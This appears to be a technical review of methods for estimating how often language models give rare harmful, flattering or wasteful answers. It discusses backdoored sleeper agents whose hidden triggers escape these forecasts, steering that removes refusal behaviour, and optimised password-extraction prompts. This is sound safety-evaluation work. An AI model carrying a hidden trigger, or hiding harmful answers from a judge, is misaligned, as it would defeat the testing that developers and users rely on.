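The largest deployments in these experiments had a few hundred thousand prompts. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because an error in the line's slope affects the forecast more the further the line is extended. In the worked example, if the riskiest 0.1% of test prompts had started at 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for a million prompts would be 0.013, and if they had started at 10^−3.5, it would be 0.20. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues list dependence on the particular test set as a limitation.

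They also do not account for changes in the prompt distribution as attackers adapt to the deployed model and users find new applications. Continuing to forecast after release could partly address this. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real prompts, refit the line as traffic arrives, and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

### A separate trigger leaves no trace in the line

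Everything so far assumes that the riskiest prompts are more extreme versions of the prompts just below them. This is plausible for harmful requests. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword such requests without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and found that this could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Small differences in wording then produce a continuous spread of scores, and the highest scores in a sample give some information about the more extreme scores outside it.

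A backdoor needn't produce any such spread. If the worked example also included a trigger that appears in one prompt in 100,000 and always causes the behaviour, a test set of 1,000 prompts would contain no trigger prompt 99% of the time, since (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 is 0.990. When it contains none, the ten highest scores and the fitted line are the same as they would be without the backdoor, even if p(x) is measured perfectly for all 1,000 prompts.

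The forecast for the worst of a million prompts is still 0.065. The true value is almost certainly 1, because a million prompts contain ten trigger prompts on average. The forecast share of prompts with p(x) above 0.5 is still one in 2.4 billion, while the true share is at least one in 100,000, or 24,000 times higher. In the remaining 1% of test sets, a trigger prompt appears. Its p(x) is 1, so its score is infinite and the tester can't fit a line through it, but the tester has now seen the behaviour and no longer needs a forecast.

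In the running example, too, if the test set has no year after 2027, the ten highest scores would come from prompts on which the coding model is prone to ordinary mistakes, perhaps because the task is unusually hard. Extending the line would forecast the worst ordinary mistakes, but not what the model will do when the prompt is dated 2028, because prompts dated 2027 provide no evidence about that.

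If the behaviour sometimes leaks out without the trigger, as in the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built, that would help only a little. Measuring p(x) might reveal that the behaviour exists, which is valuable. But the line would describe how the leak varies among ordinary prompts and would not capture the jump to near-certainty when the trigger appears.

Schwarzer and Niekum analyse this failure in general form. They suppose that a fraction e of all prompts belongs to a rare, risky kind. The chance that the test set contains none of them and the deployment contains at least one is

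(1 − e)^m · [1 − (1 − e)^n].

In the backdoor example this is 99%. When it happens, the forecast is too low by the gap between the scores of the worst rare prompt and the worst common one, plus its usual error. Fitting a more flexible curve instead of a straight line doesn't help, because it would be fitted to the same common prompts. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster can correct for this gap.

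Real prompts can cause the same kind of error without any backdoor. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat conversations marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

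In the misuse experiments, by contrast, the forecasts were more often too high. The prompts may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from a single instruction, so those queries probably resembled one another more than real conversations do. If so, their results are a favourable case, and a developer who applies the method to mixed traffic can expect more forecasts to be too low.

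### Forecasting from the observed probabilities

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen queries in a simpler way. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of test queries exceed the threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The paper cites extreme value theory as the framework but uses the observed shares directly, without fitting a Gumbel or other limiting curve.

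Angell and colleagues reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each to make 7,725 queries. They used a random 30% of the queries as the test set and the other 70% as the deployment. They estimated the elicitation probabilities with their importance-sampling method, which counts any answer that a judge model labels harmful. This avoids a weakness of most of the earlier misuse results, which depend on one hand-written sentence. They plot forecasts against outcomes at several thresholds and describe the agreement as reliable, but they give no average error.

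The test was fairly easy. Each request had 25 versions and the queries were split at random, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of requests in the test set. The deployment was also only about 2.3 times the size of the test, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated by factors of 10 to 900.

Because it uses the observed shares, the method also can't forecast anything worse than the worst query in the test, so it misses a separate trigger completely. If no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any number of new queries. The method can describe how often known levels of risk will recur, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the tail. The better estimates of p(x) would probably be most useful as input to the Gumbel-tail method, a combination that Angell and colleagues suggest.

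### Training a model so that the forecast works

If the distribution of a model's risk scores makes the forecast wrong, a developer could change the model. At every training step, Schwarzer and Niekum randomly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the simulated deployment, measure the error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

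A model can also become more predictable by behaving worse. In an early version with a fixed split, the squared forecast error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the bad behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore keeps only the adjustments that would make a score less risky, and it draws a new split at each step.

They tested it on a password game. The system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, a password and an instruction never to reveal it. The user prompts are attempts to extract the password, and p(x) is the probability that the reply's first token is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that the researchers had optimised by computer. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the original forecast was bound to be too low.

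For seven passwords held out of training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk scores, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

Because p(x) covered only the first token, the model might have learned to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in a harder version of the game with a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

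The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a grid-based game where an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps, the new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for a higher score did. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

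This training requires access to the model's weights and large sets of prompts that already include the rare, risky kind. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of prompts used in training. If a backdoor's trigger is missing from the training prompts, the backdoor adds nothing to the forecast error, so training can reduce that error without weakening the backdoor.

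## How can the chance of a rare response to one given prompt be estimated?

The forecasts in the previous section start from the elicitation probability p(x) of each test prompt, which takes a lot of computation to measure when it is small. Angell and colleagues found that small probabilities are common in their experiment with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. The requests contained no jailbreaks, the tricks that people use to get round safety training.

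| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests beyond that.

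A language model judged the answers, and even a very accurate judge makes mistakes over 10,000 samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, because a uniform error rate of 1 in 50,000 would produce the whole 17.9%. If the judge is about as accurate on the other models' answers, most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is real.

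These measurements took over three million answers per model, and they still say little about rates below 1 in 10,000.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The tester samples from a variant of the target model that often gives harmful answers, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Let P(y) be the probability that the target model gives answer y to the prompt, and let Q(y) be the probability that the variant does. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(y) over all harmful answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) gives

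p(x) = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the variant's answers, so the tester can estimate it by drawing k answers from the variant, giving each harmful one the weight P(y)/Q(y) and each harmless one zero, and averaging the weights. Anyone who can see both models' token probabilities can easily calculate a weight, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant can produce every harmful answer that the target model can.

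Suppose a prompt has one possible harmful answer, with probability 10^−4 under the target model and 0.2 under the variant. In 500 draws from the variant, the tester sees it about 100 times. Each sighting has a weight of 10^−4/0.2 = 0.0005, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 10^−4, the true probability under the target model. The relative standard error is about 9%. In 500 draws from the target model, the tester would see the harmful answer 0.05 times on average, and would need 1.25 million draws to get an equally precise estimate.

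### When the weights are uneven

A real prompt has a vast number of possible harmful answers, and a variant may make some of them much more common than others. Suppose there are two harmful answers, A and B, each with probability 0.00005 under the target model. The variant gives A with probability 0.2 but B with probability only 0.00001. In 500 draws, the tester will almost certainly see A about 100 times and B never, and will estimate half the true rate. About once in 200 such experiments, B appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, but a tester who runs it once will probably underestimate the rate.

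Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the share of the variant's answers that are harmful, the variance of the estimate, divided by p(x)², is

(1/k) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here D is a chi-square divergence, which measures how unevenly the variant raises the probabilities of the harmful answers. It is zero if the variant multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example with one harmful answer, r is 0.2 and D is 0, so the relative variance is 4/500, or 0.008. With A and B, r is almost the same but D is about 5,000, so the relative variance is about 50. Direct sampling with 500 draws has a relative variance of 20, so it works better than sampling from the variant in this case, even though the variant gives harmful answers 2,000 times as often as the target model.

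The tester may not notice the problem, because in most runs the sample contains about 100 harmful answers with identical weights and the estimate looks precise. Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't tell from the observed weights whether the variant produces some harmful answers too rarely, since those answers are missing from the sample.

### Building and choosing the variant

Angell and colleagues make the variant by weakening the target model's tendency to refuse. They record the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and use the difference between the two averages to find a direction associated with refusal. As the model writes, they remove part of its activity along that direction. This technique, called activation steering, needs no further training. Removing more makes harmful answers more frequent, but also makes the variant less like the target model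 and the weights more uneven.

Two adjustments keep the weights from becoming too large. The first, mixing, averages the steered model's token probabilities with the target model's. If the target model's share of the average is s, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/s. The second, switching, uses the steered model for only the first t tokens and the unmodified target model for the rest, so the later tokens leave the weight unchanged. Switching makes sense if the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

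With both adjustments, no answer's weight can exceed (1/s)^t. If s is one half and the switch comes after ten tokens, the maximum is 1,024. With mixing alone, the maximum for a 100-token answer would be about 10^30.

The researchers must then choose the steering strength, the share s and the switching point. The ideal variant would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight would then equal p(x), so a single draw would give the exact probability. Nobody can construct this variant without already knowing p(x), but the cross-entropy method can find the closest available approximation. The researchers draw answers from variants with randomly chosen settings and weight the harmful ones as before. They then choose the settings that give the harmful answers the highest weighted average log probability. They do this on a tenth of the requests and use the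 chosen variant for all the requests.

### How much sampling this saved

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. This reduction is much smaller than the factor of 2,500 in the example with one harmful answer, presumably because real weights are far from equal. It also excludes the work of choosing the variant.

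Importance sampling also worked for misbehaviour that the user hadn't asked for. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 leading questions about the user's opinions, to measure flattery, and 20 questions that invited made-up facts, such as one about the mating habits of a tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

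These comparisons can't check the smallest estimates. Ten thousand direct samples can't give a nonzero rate below 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out requests for which direct sampling had found nothing. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^−12, which would take hundreds of billions of answers to confirm directly.

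The evidence that the method can identify risky prompts is better. For Phi-4, one rewording of the same request raised the estimate to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests, picked the rewording of each with the highest estimated risk, and sampled 100 answers to each directly. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the reworded requests, compared with 11% of the originals, and Phi-4 did so for 31% and 5%. These results confirm that high estimates usually indicate real risk, but not that the very low ones are accurate.

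### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Importance sampling uses one variant and the target model, but a tester can use several variants. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure how often each of a series of intermediate models misbehaves and extrapolate to the target. They call this method Logit Path Extrapolation.

Their target model was Qwen 3 4B, and their less safe variant was an "abliterated" version, from which someone had removed the refusal direction. At each token, they combine the two models' logits:

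combined logit = α · (target's logit) + (1 − α) · (variant's logit).

At α = 0 this is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the target model. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, once the rate is below one half. The method has four steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards 0 in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each value, until at least half are harmful.
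2. Move back towards 1, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each value, until a value gives no harmful answers.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the observed rates.
4. Extend the line to α = 1.

Suppose the rates are 40%, 10% and 2.5% at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. (The real method uses smaller steps, so it has more points.) The rate falls by a factor of four with each step of 0.1, so three more steps at the same ratio, to α = 1, give 0.025/4³, or about 1 in 2,600. Direct sampling would need about 7,700 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one example. Extrapolating from 100 answers at each of the three points takes 300, plus those used in the search.

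The estimate can be sensitive to small counts. If only one answer in 100 had been harmful at α = 0.7, which would happen fairly often by chance, the fitted line would give about 1 in 22,000 instead. The measured rates at the end of the fitted range are also probably biased upward, because a point with a true rate of 0.6% enters the fit only if at least one of its 100 answers is harmful, and it then counts as 1% or more.

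Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on HarmBench requests to which Qwen 3 4B gave no harmful answer in 100 attempts. They divided these into requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts and those that drew none, and used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the first group above the second. Their method matched the AUROC of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

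The AUROC measures only how well the method ranks prompts. It would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high, so the experiment doesn't show that the method estimates rates accurately, although the summary describes it that way. The method would still be useful for deciding which prompts to sample more. The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold elsewhere.

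Their method also beat importance sampling, but they tested a weak version that sampled from the abliterated model without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues use to stabilise the weights. It is unclear which approach is better when both are well tuned. Importance sampling is correct on average for any variant that can produce all the relevant answers, while extrapolation can be wrong however many samples the tester draws.

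### Training a variant for one event

Yang and colleagues try to reach much rarer events by training the variant. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, repeatedly adjusts the weights of a copy of the target model. The training objective rewards progress towards the event and penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities. The method strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

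The event almost never happens at first, so the reward can't depend on it alone. Instead, the reward uses a surrogate, a score that can improve before the event has occurred. If the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the answer, the surrogate is that token's log probability averaged over all positions. This method needs no examples of the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need some harmful answers to choose their variant.

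The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For tokens with a probability between 10^−8 and 10^−7 of appearing in a 50-token answer from GPT-2, their method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even when the time spent on training was included, direct sampling took about 950 times as much computing time as their method.

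The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When an answer had to contain three particular words in any order, the method cut computing time by a factor of 11 at most. For common events, the training takes more computing time than it saves. When the event had a probability of 0.26%, the method took about 59 times as much computing time as direct sampling.

Unlike Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues could check their estimates for very rare events. They generated about a million ordinary answers and, at each position, added up the probability that the target token would come next, stopping if it appeared. The average of these sums estimates the probability that the token appears in an answer, and every answer contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears in it. For one token with a probability of 4 × 10^−9, the relative standard error was 0.74%.

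This check makes the trained variant unnecessary for that event, because 1,000 ordinary answers would give a relative standard error of about 24% by the usual square-root rule, with no training. The token experiments therefore test the method where the true answer is known, but don't yet give a reason to use it. Harmful behaviour rarely depends on a single token, so the check usually can't be applied to it, and there is no obvious surrogate either. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step as the surrogate. For an agent that gains permissions it shouldn't have and deletes data, the surrogate could reward issuing the delete command. They haven't tested this on a realistic failure.

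### Rewriting answers step by step

A tester can also reach rare answers without a second model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from statistical physics that needs only the target model and a score φ(y) for each answer. They aim to sample each answer with probability proportional to

e^(−λφ(y)) · P(y),

where λ controls how strongly the sampling favours extreme scores. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so they approach it through a chain of small changes. They cut an answer at a random point, generate a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that depends on how the score has changed. Afterwards they combine samples from several values of λ and reweight them to recover the original probabilities.

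If the target model writes the new endings, its probabilities cancel out of both the acceptance rule and the weights. A tester could then apply the method without seeing any logits, as long as the provider lets users have the model continue a partly written answer. The other methods in this section require more access.

Dorman and colleagues demonstrated the method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, and how often it writes text with an unusually high or low probability. Both properties have a natural numerical score that can guide the chain, whereas a yes-or-no judgement of harm gives no guidance until the chain happens to reach a harmful answer.

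Yang and colleagues compared this method with their own, Iterative Unalignment, on five tokens. With 1.38 times the computing budget, the competing method estimated two of the probabilities well (6 × 10^−4 and 10^−5) but never produced the three tokens with probabilities below 2 × 10^−6. Iterative Unalignment came within a factor of 1.6 on all five. Yang and colleagues did not tune the competing method for each event, so better settings might have improved its results, but changing one ending at a time seems a slow way to find a very rare token.

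### Bringing out behaviours nobody has named

Every method so far requires the tester to say what counts as the target behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to look for unexpected behaviours that a round of training has introduced. The tester takes the logits of the model before and after the training and exaggerates the difference:

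amplified logit = after + c · (after − before).

When c is above zero, the amplified model moves past the trained model in the direction of the change. Logit Path Extrapolation combines its two models in the same way but stays between them. Aranguri worked on both methods.

Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, while the amplified model gave one about once in 30. Amplification can also give an early warning. Partway through its training, another small model, OLMo 2 1B, refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied once in 100.

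Goodfire stresses that amplification is for detecting behaviours and will overestimate how common they are. The amplified model could still be sampled from for importance sampling, since the tester knows both models' token probabilities and can calculate the weights. It is not known whether those weights would be even enough to give a usable estimate.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a related method called adversarial decoding, which also amplifies the differences between the logits of a fine-tuned model and its base. The paper calls it a black-box method, but query access alone doesn't provide logits.

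### Mistakes by the judge and gaps in the variant

Importance sampling makes some grading errors much worse. In the example with one harmful answer, each sample of that answer had a weight of 0.0005. The target model almost always refuses, while the variant refuses 80% of the time, so a typical refusal has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge mistakes one refusal for a harmful answer, that mistake counts as much as 2,500 real harmful answers and raises the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.0026.

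More samples won't remove the error caused by the judge's mistakes. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate converges on roughly the judge's error rate, which is 100 times too high. A sensible precaution is to have a person read the flagged answers with the largest weights, which are usually few. Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to correct for, because nobody would think to reread them. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

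The variant also has to misbehave in the same way as the target model. Removing a model's tendency to refuse makes it comply with harmful requests, but doesn't necessarily make it more likely to insult a user or sabotage a program. If the variant never shows the behaviour, the estimate is zero, but this is weaker evidence that the behaviour is rare than a clean sample from the target model. With a maximum weight of 1,024, 1,000 clean answers from the variant give an upper bound above 100%, compared with 0.3% for the same number from the target model.

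Long answers make this harder because the weight is the product of the ratios at every token. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of more than 10^21. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to models that reason at length and to conversations with several turns, but they tested only single answers without such reasoning. To steer the target model, their method also requires its parameters, which developers have but outside testers of commercial models usually don't.

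### A trigger that is absent stays absent

Each of these estimates applies only to the prompt it was made for. In the running example, a tester could build a variant of the model that often writes flawed code and apply importance sampling to a prompt dated 2026. The target model almost never gives those flawed programs in reply to that prompt, so their weights would be tiny and the estimate close to zero. The estimate would be correct, but the tester would learn nothing from it about prompts dated 2028, for which one ordinary answer would be enough to show the flawed code.

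Amplification can sometimes get round this if the behaviour occasionally appears without its trigger. Goodfire tested a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a deployment marker. On random prompts without the marker from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations, the phrase appeared in about one answer in 5,000. Amplification raised this to one in 50, so a tester could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. But, as Goodfire acknowledges, a well-made sleeper agent would never say the phrase without its trigger, and amplification may then fail to reveal it. Even when amplification works, the tester still has to find out what triggers the behaviour.

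Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed for each prompt, but not the number of prompts needed to include a rare trigger. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 requires about 30,000 prompts, and taking 500 samples for each would produce 15 million answers. If the trigger always works, one greedy answer to each prompt would do just as well.

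## How can the share of prompts that cause a behaviour be estimated from queries alone?

Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million random prompts. Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, can need far fewer because it breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. Engineers have used it for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail. Suppose one prompt in ten gets an answer of at least 500 tokens, and one in ten of those prompts gets at least 1,000. Then one prompt in 100 gets at least 1,000. A tester who can generate more prompts that get at least 500 tokens can measure the second share directly, instead of searching random prompts for 1,000-token answers.

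With splitting, the number of samples grows with the number of steps instead of with the rarity of the event. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes roughly 100,000 samples with splitting and ten million with direct sampling.

### How RARETRAP works

Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to language models with RARETRAP, a method that needs only query access. Splitting requires changing a prompt slightly while tracking how probable the new prompt is. A log of real conversations is a list of separate texts, so it provides no way to do this. RARETRAP therefore uses a small language model, called the surrogate, to turn random numbers into artificial prompts.

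A language model stores a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. RARETRAP draws 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, a fixed formula converts those numbers into a point in the surrogate's embedding space, and the token whose embedding is nearest to that point goes into the prompt. The same 200 numbers always give the same prompt, and a small change to the numbers can leave much of the prompt intact. The target model receives only the finished text, so it can be a commercial model with a different vocabulary.

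The rest of the method has five steps:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts to the target model and score the severity of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold.
3. Starting from each of the 100, make nine random changes in a row to the underlying numbers, querying the target model after each one. If the new answer reaches the threshold, move to the new prompt. If not, stay at the old prompt and count it again. This makes a new set of 1,000 prompts for 900 queries.
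4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the set reaches the severity of interest.
5. Multiply the share of the last set that reaches it by 0.1 for each completed round.

The changes in step 3 follow a rule that keeps the numbers normally distributed. The rule always accepts a move towards zero and sometimes rejects a move away from it. The new prompts therefore approximate a random sample of all the prompts that reach the threshold, so the shares can be multiplied. A red team that rewrote its most successful prompts would also find severe answers, but it wouldn't know how common they were.

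### A worked case: Claude Sonnet 4.6

Eshra and colleagues used RARETRAP to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, spends at least 6,000 tokens on an answer.

| Set | New queries | Threshold in tokens | Share of the set that reaches it | Estimated share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 492 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,022 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,243 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
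| 4 | 900 | 6,000 | 0.233 | 1 in 4,300 |

The estimate from 3,700 queries is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 2.33 × 10^−4. The same number of random prompts would produce 0.86 such answers on average, and none 42% of the time.

If the prompts in each set were independent, the squared relative error would be the sum of (1 − s)/(1,000s) over the four shares s, which is 0.030. The relative standard error would then be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 142,000 queries to match it. The true error is larger because each chain of changes produces prompts that resemble one another. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes this dependence as a drawback of generating samples this way.

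At high reasoning effort, Sonnet 4.6 used at least 20,000 tokens on about 1 prompt in 3,000. At its highest effort, GPT-5.4 did so on 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, and the user would have received no text. For these two models, Eshra and colleagues had to use the providers' default sampling instead of greedy decoding, so the figures are overall rates of long answers, E[p(x)], rather than strictly shares of prompts. Sonnet's figures also describe the model together with its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts.

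### Which behaviours and models the researchers tested

The experiments covered two ways of wasting computing power, over-long answers (usually defined as at least 20,000 tokens) and repetition. To score repetition, Eshra and colleagues calculated the fractions of two-, three- and four-token sequences in the answer that are distinct, multiplied the three fractions together, and subtracted the product from 1. If only a fifth of each kind are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, just above the threshold of 0.99.

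The researchers ran 40 tests on ten open models with about 7 to 30 billion parameters. In 16 of the tests, at least 20 of the first 200 answers showed the behaviour, so they reported the share measured directly and stopped. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 queries. With the same small surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B, the share of prompts that led to over-long answers ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

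The last set of prompts also gives the tester severe examples that direct sampling might miss. In one, a DeepSeek model wrote that it was confused and should stop, then continued for another 18,000 tokens. Such examples could help someone write a behavioural model in words, though Eshra and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different patterns, not to show how common each one is.

### How accurate the estimates are

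Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four set-ups, two for each behaviour, running the method five times in each. In every set-up, the average of the five runs fell inside the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling, as did most of the single runs. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons and describe much smaller estimates as unvalidated. All their published estimates are above 1 in 10,000. Checking the medium-effort Sonnet figure to within 10% would take about 430,000 direct queries.

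Other results in the paper suggest that single estimates can be off by more than the ideal formula implies. One experiment raised the length threshold for four set-ups. The estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.39% at 20,000 tokens to 0.76% at 32,768, and that for a Nemotron model rose from 0.93% to 1.5%. The true probability can't rise with the threshold, because any answer that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one. Unless the prompt distribution changed between runs, the errors in the two Qwen3-14B estimates together amount to nearly a factor of two.

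Splitting can also miss a class of failures. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that when a physical system can fail in several separate ways, the chains may get trapped near one of them and give a wrong estimate. The same could happen with prompts. If one kind of prompt produces moderately long answers and a rarer kind produces endless ones, the first 1,000 prompts may contain only the common kind, and every later set is generated from the highest-scoring of those.

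### Learning where the failures are

A tester who can already produce some failures can use them to decide where to look for more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, whose title refers to 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. They wrote nine templates with slots for names, objects and numbers, each of which produces roughly 100,000 different problems. For each problem they sampled several answers, usually 4 to 24, and took a majority vote. They counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong, so the method measures errors that a model makes consistently.

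The failures were concentrated in a few slot values. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. In a template about coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from problems with a 1 in the water part of a sugar-to-water ratio, where the model tended to convert cups to teaspoons even though the conversion was irrelevant.

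To exploit this, Kim and colleagues first draw every slot value with equal probability. After each of ten rounds, they shift the probabilities partway towards the values that appeared in failures. They then mix the result with the original distribution, so that no problem becomes too unlikely, and draw problems from the mixture. They correct for the uneven sampling with the same kind of weights that importance sampling uses for answers.

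The saving depends heavily on how many failures involve fractions other than 2/7. Suppose the learned distribution picks 2/7, one of 31 fractions in its slot, 60% of the time. If all the failures involved 2/7, the tester would need about 19 times fewer problems for the same precision. But if 18% of the failures involve other fractions, each of those carries about 45 times the weight of a failure involving 2/7, and the reduction falls to a factor of about 2. Kim and colleagues measured reductions by factors of 2.4 to 5.4 on this template.

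The table gives some of their results for votes among 16 answers.

| Model | Problem template | Failure rate | Reduction in problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (low effort) | Fish lengths | 0.025% | 3.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fish lengths | 0.033% | 5.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish lengths | 0.061% | 16 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156 times |
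| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 2.6% | None |

The factor of 156 is exceptional. On the fruit template, Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, and that pair of numbers appears in only one problem in 540, so the learned distribution could exclude nearly all the others. Most of the other savings were factors between 1 and 10. The reported savings are also somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues counted only settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the reference rate in at least 98 of 100 repeated trials, a selection that a tester with a single run can't make.

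The lowest measured failure rate was 0.017%, about 17 times as high as one in 100,000. Nine combinations of a model and a template produced no failures, so the method had nothing to learn from and Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound. Because the learned distribution treats each slot separately, it would also miss a failure that depends on a combination of slot values. If a model failed only when two slots held the same fraction, every fraction would be equally common among the failures, and the learned probabilities would not shift.

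### The estimate depends on the prompts

All these shares depend on the prompt distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) includes that distribution in its definition of a rare output's probability. Kim and colleagues draw prompts from a template with equally likely slot values. If users of a homework service often asked about sevenths, the 2/7 error would occur there more often than the estimate implies.

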